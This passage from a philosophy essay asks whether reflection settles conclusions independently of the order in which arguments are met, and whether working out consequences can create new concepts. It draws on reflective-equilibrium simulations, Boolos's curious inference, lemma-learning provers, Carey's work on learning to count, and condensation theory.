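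These results make it hard to believe that a philosopher's verdict on such a case depends only on what her concepts imply. They don't yet show path dependence, because the influence came from something she had read a minute earlier. If the next questionnaire could sway her the other way, the earlier order has not fixed her view. The finding about principles would have been better evidence of a lasting effect, but the 2015 study did not replicate it. In that study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was not a close repetition of the original, since only 66 philosophers were in the group most like the original one and had not heard of the earlier research.

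Some other evidence suggests that cases influence principles. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. That result concerns which cases people saw, though, not their order. None of these comparisons measured what the participants believed a month later. To test whether order has a lasting effect, an investigator could randomly assign students to meet two arguments in different orders and question them again after years of study.

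### Eleven years of philosophers' opinions

The PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020, asked professional philosophers for their views on long-running disputes. The results give a rough check on whether philosophers converge as they keep thinking. In both years about 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Support for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of our opinions, rose from 56% to 62%, and the share who would divert the trolley fell from 68% to 63%. The second survey included a much wider group of philosophers, so changes of this size may partly reflect who answered.

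On these questions, the profession did not move far towards agreement. Path dependence would explain this, but so would differences in starting values, or calculations that take longer than eleven years. Path dependence would also not show up in the averages if different philosophers met the arguments in different orders and the effects cancelled out. The surveys are evidence against the hope that philosophers are close to finishing a shared calculation, but they don't show why philosophers still disagree.

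### A formal model of going back and forth

A simulation can send the same thinker through the same process many times, which nobody can do with a real philosopher. Researchers have simulated reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements and her principles to each other until they fit. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) suggest that the method's popularity reflects how well it matches the way many philosophers are inclined to work. The same three philosophers had earlier turned it into a program, which they describe in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021).

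The program starts from a fixed list of sentences, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Three measures determine how good her position is. Account measures how closely the theory's consequences match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is higher when she has kept more of her initial commitments, C₀. The overall score is

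Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀),

where the weights α add up to 1. The person first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score. Then she keeps the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Her score never falls and there are only finitely many positions, so she always reaches an end point.

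For example, a person might believe that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle "one must let five die if saving them requires killing one" implies her beliefs about the judge and the bridge but contradicts her belief about the bystander. In a simulation of this case in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023), she adopts the principle and gives up her belief about the bystander.

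Beisbart and colleagues also describe a case with two equally good end points. Call the person's initial verdicts A, B, C, D and E, and suppose that two principles are available:

- P implies A, B and C, and rules out D.
- Q implies C, D and E, and rules out B.

She can't hold both principles. The best first theory is either Q with A or P with E, and the two score the same because the situation is symmetrical. The program chooses between them at random. If it chooses Q with A, she rejects B. She then removes A as a separate principle because her theory is simpler without it, and stops holding A as a verdict because nothing in her theory supports it. She ends with Q and the verdicts C, D and E. If the program had chosen P with E, she would have ended with P and the verdicts A, B and C. Further thought will never make these two outcomes agree, because each is a best possible position by her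 own standards.

### How often do the end points differ?

Beisbart and colleagues ran the program on the small network of sentences that contains this case, starting from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95% of the runs, the person ended with the highest score available from her starting point. That is reassuring about the procedure, but several positions can share the highest score.

Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and their negations, with two different sets of initial commitments for each. He counted only full equilibria, which have the highest possible score and in which the commitments are exactly the consequences of the theory. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, however the program broke ties. But when both starting points in a network led to only one, it was the same one in only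 27% of cases. In this model, the outcome depends much more on the initial commitments than on how ties are broken.

The process did bring people somewhat closer. At the start, only 7% of the pairs could have combined their commitments without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of end points. The size of the increase depended on the weights. The figure rose from 18% to 57% when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, but only from 13% to 23% when it had a weight of 0.10, because people who value simple theories have fewer to choose from. So a person's conclusions follow from her starting points only if those include her taste for simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires any particular weights.

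Freivogel's 77% probably understates how much order matters, because his simulated people consider every theory and every set of commitments at once rather than meeting arguments in some order. Random tie-breaking is the only source of path dependence in his simulation, and he points out that there would be more opportunities for ties with many more sentences.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who meet cases one at a time, as readers of thought experiments do. A case is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as YYYN, and a rule consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. Suppose someone's rule covers YYYN and everything that differs from it in at most one place. She then meets NYYY, which differs in two places, and has a strong intuition that it belongs. She can ignore the intuition,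 postpone the case, loosen the limit or move the centre. If she moves the centre by one place, either NYYN or YYYY would bring NYYY within the limit. Suppose the next case is YYNY and she has no intuition about it. She accepts it if her centre is YYYY, because it differs in one place, but rejects it if her centre is NYYN, because it differs in three. Two people who start with the same rule and have the same intuitions can therefore disagree even though both follow the method correctly.

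When ten simulated people began with different rules, they usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. They often diverged even when they all began with the same rule, and they diverged more when they considered the cases in different orders. Having more intuitions also increased the divergence, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule forced another choice. The group came close to agreement only when its members shared almost everything, including the order of the cases and their habits for resolving conflicts.

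Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find agreement even harder. This is doubtful for one simplification, which is that their simulated people can never reconsider a case they have accepted or rejected. This rule ensures that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes early choices permanent, like the extra balls in the second urn. Real philosophers often reopen old cases. Actual reflection probably lies somewhere between this model and Freivogel's, in which people can revise everything at once.

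Nobody in either model talks to anyone else. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would produce agreement much faster, and they mention teachers who tell students which analysis of a thought experiment most people accept. But if everyone in a profession learns the same cases in the same order from the same textbooks, they may agree only because they share that sequence. A different sequence might have led them all from the same initial views to a different conclusion.

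### Answers that every order reaches

The experiments give strong evidence of noise, or at least of influences that persist after a minute's thought and among people with doctorates. The simulations show that an orderly process of reflection can also be path dependent, but they don't show how often human reflection is. Even without knowing that, a defender of the computation view can say that a person's concepts and values settle only the questions that the person would eventually answer the same way whatever order they met the arguments in. In the case of the five verdicts, the person keeps C on both paths, so C is settled, but B and D are not.

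This also means that Bob can be wrong by his own standards even if nobody can now persuade him. That would happen if he firmly rejected C because of a slip in his reasoning, when every careful path from his starting point leads to accepting it. He can't be wrong in this way about B and D, and the defender has to accept that Bob's starting point gives no answer on them.

The proposal needs a limit on which paths count. If they include being bullied, drugged or told only one side, hardly anything will be settled. But people disagree about which influences distort reflection, and a person's opinion about that may depend on what she heard first. The answers would also be settled only for a given starting point. In another set of simulations, Freivogel tried every possible set of initial commitments in 30 networks. In each network, every sentence was accepted at some end point and rejected at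 another. When he compared end points reached from the same starting point, this happened in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

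## Can working out consequences produce a new concept?

The simulated thinkers in these models accept and reject sentences from a fixed list and never coin terms. Philosophers often do, as Parfit did with "mere addition" and "the Repugnant Conclusion". If forming a concept is different from working out consequences, the computation view leaves out a large part of philosophy. A defender's best reply is that a reasoner with limited time must form new concepts to reach more than a few consequences. This reply covers concepts that she can define or construct from those she already has.

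### What definitions and lemmas add

Suppose someone who can already talk about whole numbers and division introduces the word "prime" for a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. She can rewrite any sentence containing "prime" without it, so the word doesn't let her prove anything about division that she couldn't prove before. Logicians call an enlarged theory like hers a conservative extension. If T is the old theory and T⁺ the enlarged one, then for every sentence φ in the old vocabulary,

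if T⁺ proves φ, then T proves φ.

A definition is safe in this way only if the term is new, as "mere addition" was when Parfit defined it. Meno took a risk when he defined "virtue", a word already in use, and anyone who defines "knowledge" runs the same risk.

Mathematicians also prove lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a theorem. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in first-order logic, which allows general statements about individuals but not about sets of individuals. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains that a lemma can be removed by copying its proof into each place where the main argument relies on it. Once all the lemmas are gone, the proof contains only parts of the premises and the conclusion, or instances of those parts. A reasoner who could manage such proofs would never have to think of anything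 that the question didn't already mention.

However, the copies can make a proof much longer. Suppose a child can reach the first stair of a long staircase, and from any stair she can reach the next. Proving directly that she can reach the stair 1,024 steps higher takes 1,024 uses of the rule. A shorter proof first uses the rule twice to show that from any stair she can reach the one two steps higher. Using that lemma twice gives four steps, using the next one twice gives eight, and the tenth lemma gives 1,024. The proof needs 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 uses of the rule or a lemma. For 2ⁿ stairs it needs 2n + 1, so when n is 100 it takes 201 uses instead of about 10³⁰.

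According to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, removing lemmas can make a proof exponentially longer even in propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Around 1980, the logicians Statman and Orevkov proved that in first-order logic the growth can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave a valid first-order inference whose proof fits on a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

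A computer can sometimes find useful lemmas by calculation. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) describes an algorithm that looks for regularities in a proof without lemmas and uses them to introduce lemmas. For one family of theorems, the shortest proofs without lemmas are longer than 2ⁿ, and the algorithm turns them into proofs whose length grows only in proportion to n. But the algorithm needs the long proof as its input, and someone who already has that proof has much less need of the lemma.

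### A proof that needs new sets

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), Boolos described a case in which even lemmas are not enough, as long as they stay within first-order logic. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in full. Written with ordinary numbers, the premises are:

1. f(n, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has a certain property, D.
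5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The obvious way to prove the conclusion is to calculate f(5, 5) and then apply the fifth premise repeatedly, starting from 1, until reaching that number. But f grows extremely fast. The first three premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Boolos proved that every derivation of the conclusion in a standard first-order system contains at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than any creature or machine could ever write down.

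His own proof takes a page or two. It uses second-order logic, which can also speak about sets, and a principle called comprehension: for any condition we can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Boolos introduces three sets:

- N contains whatever belongs to every inductive set.
- E contains the members of N that have D.
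- M contains each n for which f(n, x) is in E whenever x is in N.

By the fourth and fifth premises, E is inductive. To show that M is inductive too, we first show that 1 is in M. The value f(1, 1) is 2, which is in E. If f(1, x) is in E, then so is f(1, x) + 2, which is f(1, x + 1). The values of x for which f(1, x) is in E therefore form an inductive set, which includes all of N, so 1 is in M.

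Now suppose n is in M. Again, f(n + 1, 1) = 2 is in E. If f(n + 1, x) is in E, it is also in N, and because n is in M, f(n, f(n + 1, x)) is in E. By the third premise, that number is f(n + 1, x + 1). The same reasoning as before then shows that n + 1 is in M. Since M is inductive, it includes all of N, including 5. So f(5, 5) is in E and has D, and the proof does not require calculating f(5, 5).

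The new sets yield no conclusions in the old vocabulary that did not already follow from the premises. But N, unlike "prime", is not an abbreviation, because its definition refers to every inductive set. No first-order sentence can do that, so a thinker can construct N only if she can already reason about sets in general.

In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues used Boolos's problem to test automated theorem provers that can reason about sets. None solved it without help. The researchers supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one for the statement that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With these, a prover called E found a short proof in 13.8 seconds, and two others took 86 and 231 seconds. When the researchers merged the definitions into one, E needed less than half a second. The provers found all the lemmas themselves.

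These machines drew the consequences easily once someone had provided the right concept. Benzmüller and colleagues blame the design of the provers, which search for proofs without lemmas and rarely introduce anything that the problem doesn't mention. They call the missing ability "shorthand invention". Their result concerns the provers of 2022 and doesn't show a limit of machines in general. Aryal notes that machine learning can now generate complex proofs on an unprecedented scale.

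### Who needs the concept?

A reasoner with unlimited time would not need N. She could go from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time, and anything she could learn about D with N, she could also learn without it. The strong form of the computation view describes what such a reasoner would conclude, so it can leave out concepts like N. But whether a bounded reasoner can ever prove that f(5, 5) has D depends on whether she has N or something like it.

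Path dependence can also arise when two people with the same premises form different conservative concepts. These concepts don't change what follows from the premises, so with unlimited time the two people would agree about everything in their shared vocabulary. In an actual lifetime, they may come to know very different things. Some of the disagreement between philosophical schools could be of this kind, with each school able to reach conclusions that would take the other too long.

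Most intermediate steps in actual mathematics do much less work than N. Aryal studied proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and used a simple rule for when a lemma makes a proof shorter. If a lemma's own proof has p steps and the main proof uses the lemma u times, stating it separately saves space when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A ten-step lemma used three times passes, since 20 is more than 4. A lemma used only once never passes. In mathlib, a large library of proofs written by people, 74% of the intermediate claims are used once, so they make the argument easier to follow without shortening it. But some of mathlib's proofs would be more than 2³⁰⁰ times as long without their intermediate claims.

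Aryal also estimated how much shorter each proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible reduction, while those in a sample from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics achieve 31%. Among proofs that don't use automated tools, the figures are 86% and 55%. Part of the difference may come from editing, since mathlib's contributors review and shorten one another's proofs and want their lemmas to be reusable. Still, OpenAI's systems reached correct conclusions while missing many chances to shorten their proofs through reuse, which suggests that a system can be good at proving theorems without being good at choosing lemmas.

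### New objects and new suppositions

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued that some deductions require a thinker to consider things that the premises don't mention. He began from a common theory that measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. A statement with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so "the card is a spade" carries −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, and a logical truth, with probability 1, carries none. On this theory, the conclusion of a valid argument excludes no possibility that the premises leave open, so it seems that nobody could learn anything from deduction. Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction".

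His solution distinguishes surface information from depth information. Hintikka, in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, notes that some of the possibilities a statement seems to leave open are merely apparent, because they contain contradictions that take inference to find. Before Boolos's proof, for instance, it might have seemed possible that the premises were true and f(5, 5) lacked D. Such possibilities count as open for surface information but not for depth information. When someone proves that an apparent possibility is contradictory, her surface information grows, while the depth information in her premises stays the same.

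On Hintikka's account, surface information grows through steps that bring new individuals into the argument. In geometry, for example, we can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. This line isn't part of the triangle or the statement to be proved, but once we draw it, angles equal to the triangle's three lie side by side along it. The same thing happens without diagrams. To get from "everyone has a parent" to "everyone has a parent who has a parent", we have to think about three people at once, although the premise relates only two.

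Hintikka's proposal has drawn a lot of criticism. *The Scandal of Deduction* (2008) reconstructs it in detail and concludes that the distinction is useless for measuring what we gain from a deduction. Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, thinks the scandal comes from confusing whether a conclusion follows with whether anyone knows that it follows. The computation view also separates these two questions. This removes the paradox but doesn't explain why some consequences are so much harder to reach than others, which Hintikka was at least trying to explain. But his examples don't involve new concepts, because a person who draws an auxiliary line already knows what a line is.

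Hintikka's account also leaves out propositional logic, which he considered trivial because a mechanical method can settle every question in it. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, object that no known method does so in a reasonable time for all large problems. They look for the difficulty in a common kind of step, in which we suppose something we have not been told. They call such suppositions "virtual information". For example, we might know that a thief left by train or by bus, that if she took the train she is out of town, and that if she took the bus she is out of town. To conclude that she is out of town, we suppose first that she took the train and then that she took the bus. By contrast, if we know that she left by train or bus and that she did not take the train, we don't need to suppose anything to conclude that she took the bus.

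D'Agostino and Floridi turn this into a series of logics. The most basic one allows no virtual information, and a computer can check whether a conclusion follows in time that grows only with the square of the problem's size. Each further logic allows more deeply nested suppositions and takes longer to check, and the series approaches ordinary propositional logic. This gives a definite meaning to the idea that some consequences are deeper than others. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic as an alternative to Hintikka's.

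D'Agostino and Floridi compare virtual information to a problem for the inhabitants of Flatland, a fictional two-dimensional world, to show how it goes beyond the premises. To lay a triangle on top of its mirror image, Flatlanders would have to lift it out of the plane and turn it over in a space they have never experienced. The comparison goes too far, because a third dimension would be a new concept for a Flatlander, while the premises about the thief already mention the train and the bus. Virtual information explains why reasoning with familiar concepts can be hard, but it doesn't explain how new ones form.

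### A concept as a trading strategy

A logical inductor never adds a word to its language. The nearest thing it has to a concept is a pattern that one of its traders exploits. Suppose we add Boolos's premises to its axioms and look at its price on day n for the sentence "f(n, n) has D". The first three of these sentences are easy to prove directly, because f(1, 1) = 2, f(2, 2) = 4 and f(3, 3) = 16, but the direct proof of the fourth is impossibly long. The price still approaches a dollar, by Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about such sequences, because every sentence in the sequence is a theorem and is easy to write down. A trader that buys "t has D" for any t built up from 1 by adding 1 and applying f would profit if the price stayed lower. This trader acts like someone who has understood that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N, although its program contains no definition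 of N.

In this model, a new idea is a strategy that was on the list of traders from the beginning and later becomes rich. This fits well with how people often use an idea successfully before they can define or justify it, and with how an idea that keeps giving good answers gradually gains influence over what they believe.

The model doesn't explain how a thinker finds the pattern. On day n the algorithm uses only the first n traders on its list. If the traders, which are programs, are listed from shortest to longest, a 200-bit program, about as long as 25 typed characters, has roughly 2²⁰⁰ others ahead of it, so it starts trading on about day 10⁶⁰. A different order could let it start sooner, but somebody would have to know which programs to favour.

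The traders also can't reuse parts of one another's programs. If two traders both depend on recognising primes, each program has to contain its own instructions for doing so. People can learn what a prime is once and then use that concept to form others.

### Programs that build a library

DreamCoder, introduced in 2021, was an early and influential example of a program that reuses parts of its earlier solutions. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), it solved a set of programming problems, looked for components its solutions shared, and added them to a library as new named functions. It then trained a neural network to guide its next search. The training data included both its past solutions and "dreams", which were problems it made up by combining library functions at random.

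Naming a component can greatly reduce the number of programs a system has to search. Suppose a system has 10 basic operations and needs a program of 12 steps. There are 10¹² programs of that length to try. If the program it needs consists of one four-step component used three times in a row, and the system has already named that component, it can write the program in three steps chosen from 11 operations. There are only 11³ = 1,331 programs of that length. The new function is a conservative addition, since it computes nothing that the basic operations couldn't, but it makes the program practical to find.

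Later systems improved the search for shared components. One of them, Stitch, looks for the library that minimises, in effect,

length of the library + length of all the solutions rewritten with it,

so that a component earns its place by shortening the solutions more than it lengthens the library. *VeriBase* (2026) describes another, LILO, which adds a language model and documents each new component automatically. *VeriBase* itself applies the idea to proving that software is correct, where a library needs theorems about reusable pieces of code as well as the code.

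Some of the clearest recent results come from mathematical proof. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with an empty library of lemmas and tries to prove a set of training theorems, breaking the hard ones into smaller claims. It then groups similar claims, uses a language model to propose general lemmas that would help prove each group, and discards lemmas it seldom uses. After several rounds, the researchers tested the system, along with versions that lacked parts of the method, on 154 new inequality problems.

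| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| Only one round of learning | 76 |
| Only one round, without grouping similar claims | 53 |
| No library | 55 |

A good library nearly doubled the number of problems solved, but a badly organised one did not help. Across inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, the system reused 58% of its lemmas on new problems, and they contributed to 71% of its successful proofs. Language models alone solved between 0 and 3 of 29 competition problems in plane geometry, while the same models with a learned library solved between 14 and 16. But Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found that a similar system, LEGO-Prover, almost never reused its lemmas.

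These results support the claim that a bounded reasoner can improve her search by generalising from her own earlier work. They are weaker evidence that she can invent concepts this way. A lemma is a new statement in existing vocabulary, not a new term, and Zhang and colleagues report that most of the lemmas are well-known theorems. The training data of the language model that proposed them probably included many of these theorems, so the model may have been picking out known results that would help.

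Most of these systems also learn by compressing solutions they already have. People usually have to form concepts before they know what problems they will face, and *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how they do so. Two new terms might shorten someone's past arguments equally well even though only one helps with the next question. If she can't predict that question, she can't tell from her past work which term to choose.

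Boolos's concept is hard to learn by compression because nobody has the long proof that it replaces. A learner could instead compare the direct proofs for the small cases 2, 4 and 16 and look for a reason why they all succeed. Benzmüller and colleagues suggest a more direct method. Whenever a problem defines a function step by step, as Boolos's first three premises do, the method introduces the idea of an inductive set and the claim that the function's values belong to every such set. A machine that followed this method would arrive at the concept by calculation, but the researchers devised the method after studying Boolos's proof.

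## What if the new concept could not be expressed in the old vocabulary?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to the sentences of "a given formal language", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, so someone has to choose the language before trading begins. If a reasoner needs a word that her language lacks and cannot define, she has no sentence to assign a probability to. No trader can profit by betting on her question, and the theorems about logical inductors don't apply to it.

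### Carmita Wood's reason for leaving

In the early 1970s Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly made sexual advances to her. She left after eight years and applied for unemployment benefits. According to Susan Brownmiller's memoir, quoted in BroadAgenda, Wood was at a loss when the claims investigator asked why she had left. She said her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim. In 1975 she turned to a feminist group and found that every member had experienced something similar. They planned a public meeting and needed a name to advertise it. They tried "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none seemed quite right. When someone suggested "sexual harassment", they agreed at once.

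The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her main example of hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an important part of their lives because their society has unfairly left them without the means to do so. According to Fürst (2023), nobody had yet developed the concept, and someone had to develop it before Wood could understand what had happened to her. *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* instead describes what she lacked as a label, and a person who lacks only a label may already have the concept.

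The women in the group could tell that three proposed names were wrong before they had a better one, so they must already have had dispositions to sort cases. This is good evidence for the computation view. The concept also seems definable in the English of 1974, for instance as "repeated sexual attention that someone imposes on an unwilling person at work". But the women may have meant to include single incidents, or to require that the victim lose pay or promotion. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a hostile working environment could be enough without any such loss. It is hard to say whether the group's concept already covered such cases eleven years earlier or whether the court extended it.

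Some of what they discovered was also empirical. Wood could not have learned just by thinking about her own case that the same thing had happened to everyone else in the room.

Whether the people involved already had values that condemned the behaviour depends on the person. Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, writes that the new concept was both descriptive and normative, and depicted a pattern of behaviour the women already knew. They objected to being coerced and humiliated long before they had a name for this form of it. Other people thought of the same behaviour as flirting. Someone who believed both that flirting is harmless and that coercion is wrong had conflicting values about it, and the new name forced him to choose between them, much as Parfit's argument forces its readers to choose. *Hermeneutical Injustice* argues that such injustice can occur even when no concept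 is missing. The word "flirting" may have done part of the harm here by giving people a ready but wrong description.

### A word with rules but no definition

Logic gives an exact meaning to the claim that a vocabulary can't express a concept. Imagine someone who reasons about whole numbers in a first-order language with only two terms, "zero" and "the next number after". She can describe any particular number, but she cannot define "even". Every condition that this language can express is true of only finitely many numbers or of all but finitely many, and the even numbers fit neither description. She can still introduce the word by adding two rules:

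- Zero is even.
- The next number after x is even if and only if x is not.

These rules don't let her prove any new sentences in the old vocabulary, so they are a conservative extension, as the definition of "prime" was. But she can't replace "even" with a phrase from the old vocabulary, as she can with "prime". A logical inductor that used only the old language could not assign a probability to "1,024 is even".

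Giving the inductor an endless supply of unused words at the start would not avoid this. The inductor would then have a price for "1,024 is H", where H is one of the unused words, but nothing would connect H with even numbers until the list of proved statements mentioned H. H would come to mean "even" only after somebody added the two rules to the list, and logical induction doesn't explain why anyone would add those rules and not others.

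If she has a richer logic that lets her reason about sets, she can define the even numbers as those that belong to every set that contains zero and contains x + 2 whenever it contains x. So whether "even" is a new concept for her depends on what she could already express, which is easy to establish for a formal language and very hard for a person.

### Fodor's argument

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that learning can never take a person beyond what she could already express. Suppose a psychologist shows a child some cards and calls certain ones "daxes". The child guesses that a dax is anything green or round, tests this on more cards, and finds that it works. To make that guess, she must already have been able to think "green", "round" and "or". She learned that a new word goes with a concept she could already build. Fodor added that most everyday concepts, such as carburettor,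 are not built from simpler ones. If so, nobody can learn them this way, and he concluded that they must be innate.

This would fit the strong form of the computation view, because no thinker would ever need a concept she didn't start with. But it would also mean that Aristotle was born with the concept of a carburettor, which is implausible.

The psychologist Susan Carey (2004) disagrees, holding that learning sometimes creates means of representation more powerful than any the learner had at the start. Her historical example is the concept of number, which at first covered only the positive whole numbers and later included zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi. Children take a similar step when they learn to count. They first learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five, six" without knowing what the words mean. Then they learn what "one" means, and some time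 later what "two" means. At that stage, a child asked for three toys hands over a handful. After about a year of this, at around three and a half, children suddenly understand all the number words they can recite.

On Carey's account, the memorised list is a placeholder whose words have an order but no meanings yet. The child can already picture very small sets exactly. She notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set, and applies this to the rest of the list.

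Lance Rips and two colleagues objected that Carey's account assumes what it should explain. The first few number words also fit a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. This is Kripke's "quus" problem applied to children learning to count. They argued that to choose the right system, a child must already be able to represent "one more than n" for any n. Georges Rey made the related objection that Carey confuses having a concept with beginning to show it. Carey (2014) replied by trying to show how learning can produce new primitives, which are concepts that are not built from others.

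### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, turned the idea into a working model. Their learner starts with a small collection of operations, which can test whether a set has one, two or three members, remove an object from a set, apply "and", "or", "not" and "if", and move to the next word in the counting list. Each hypothesis about what the number words mean is a program built from these operations that takes a set of objects and returns a word. A program may also call itself.

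One such program understands only "one" and "two" and gives no answer for larger sets. The program for real counting works like this:

If there is one object, answer "one". Otherwise set one object aside, count the rest, and answer with the next word.

Given three ducks, it sets aside one and then another, gets "one" for the last duck, and moves along the list to "two" and "three".

The learner scores programs higher if they are short and fit what it hears, and it heavily penalises programs that call themselves. Suppose there are ten number words, and speakers choose the right one on purpose 75% of the time and otherwise pick at random. A program that predicts the word correctly assigns it a probability of 0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775. A program that gives no answer assigns it 0.1, and one that predicts a different word assigns it 0.025. Because giving no answer scores better than a wrong guess,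 the learner leaves the larger numbers undefined for a while.

Each time the learner hears "five" correctly used for five objects, the odds of the counting program over the one that stops at three rise by a factor of 0.775/0.1 = 7.75. In one of the main simulations, the penalty for self-reference is a factor of about 70 billion. Leaving aside mistakes and differences in length, 13 such examples are enough to outweigh it, because 7.75¹³ is about 360 billion. The learner goes through the same stages as children and then makes the same sudden leap, but the model doesn't predict when the leap will come, because the size of the penalty is adjustable. When Piantadosi and colleagues gave the learner data from a number system that starts again after five, it learned that system instead.

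This answers Rips, because the learner considers systems that start again and rejects them for being longer and fitting the evidence worse. But Fodor's argument still applies, because the counting program was one of the possible combinations of the learner's original operations before the learner heard any words, and the list of operations never grows. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this. They think novelty in development comes from combining old pieces in new ways, and reject only Fodor's further claim that concepts like "bureaucrat" can't be built from simpler ones.

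In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, a 2026 draft, Das, Cheyette and colleagues try to go further. In their model, the child notices that two steps along the word list match two additions of an object, and that one rule is easier to store than a separate meaning for each word. She then invents a new type of quantity, defined by the words themselves, so that "five" means one more than four even though she can't picture exactly five objects. Their model explains the experimental finding that extra practice with the numbers up to three makes the leap happen earlier, which the earlier approach does not explain. But their program chooses among 75 candidate systems, and they assume the child has a general ability to define new types, which she finds hard to use until the counting list suggests how. Fodor could reply that they have only explained how a concept becomes accessible to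 someone who could always express it.

### Can a rich enough language express everything?

A defender of the computation view can borrow a general claim from Piantadosi and colleagues. Their programs are written in a version of the lambda calculus, a notation that, with few restrictions, can express any program. If the mind is a kind of computer, every concept anyone could have corresponds to some program in this notation, so the old vocabulary could express any new concept.

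The claim is plausible but isn't enough to support the defender's position. A program can sort cases only by the information it receives, so it cannot separate welcome from unwelcome attention if its input describes only who touched whom. Being able to express a concept is also different from having it. The alphabet was enough to write the 1986 judgment long before anyone had thought of it, but nobody would say that the judgment's content followed from the alphabet.

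The more serious problem is that a language that can express every concept can also express the bad ones. It has programs for "sexual harassment", "sexual harassment on weekdays", and every deviant version of addition. On the strong form of the computation view, something about the thinker has to determine which program is the right one, because the language's expressive power can't.

### Theories of which concepts to form

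Several recent mathematical theories are attempts to define what makes a concept good. One is condensation, which Sam Eisenstat proposed in 2025. *Condensation and Relevance* explains the name by contrasting condensation with compression, which squeezes information together. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate droplets, so a person can answer a typical question by looking at a few of them.

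Suppose two women's accounts of their jobs share 10 bits of information, and each has another 5 bits of its own. There are at least three ways to store them.

| Method | Total storage | Bits to read for one account |
|---|---|---|
| Each account separately | 30 | 15 |
| Both in one compressed file | 20 | 20 |
| Shared part once, with the two remainders | 20 | 15 |

Only the last method does well on both measures, and it requires treating the shared part, which on this theory is the concept, as a separate thing.

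*A Summary of Condensation* notes that such divisions often look arbitrary because they seem to depend on a person's prior assumptions and on details of how she stores information. Eisenstat's main result, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, limits how arbitrary they can be. *Elementary Condensation* explains that, roughly, any two agents who divide the same data well enough will agree on which concepts it contains. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares the theory to John Wentworth's work on "natural latents".

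*Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and gives conditions under which each can translate the other's variables. A biased coin illustrates the two conditions. If we know the coin's bias, the first thousand tosses tell us nothing more about the second thousand. We can also estimate the bias well from either thousand alone. If Alice's variable makes the two halves independent, and Bob can recover his variable from either half, then Alice's variable determines Bob's. This is because anything in Bob's variable that Alice's left out would show up in both halves, so they would still be related once we knew Alice's variable. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other. The result still holds with small errors, which matters because a finite number of tosses never reveals the bias exactly.

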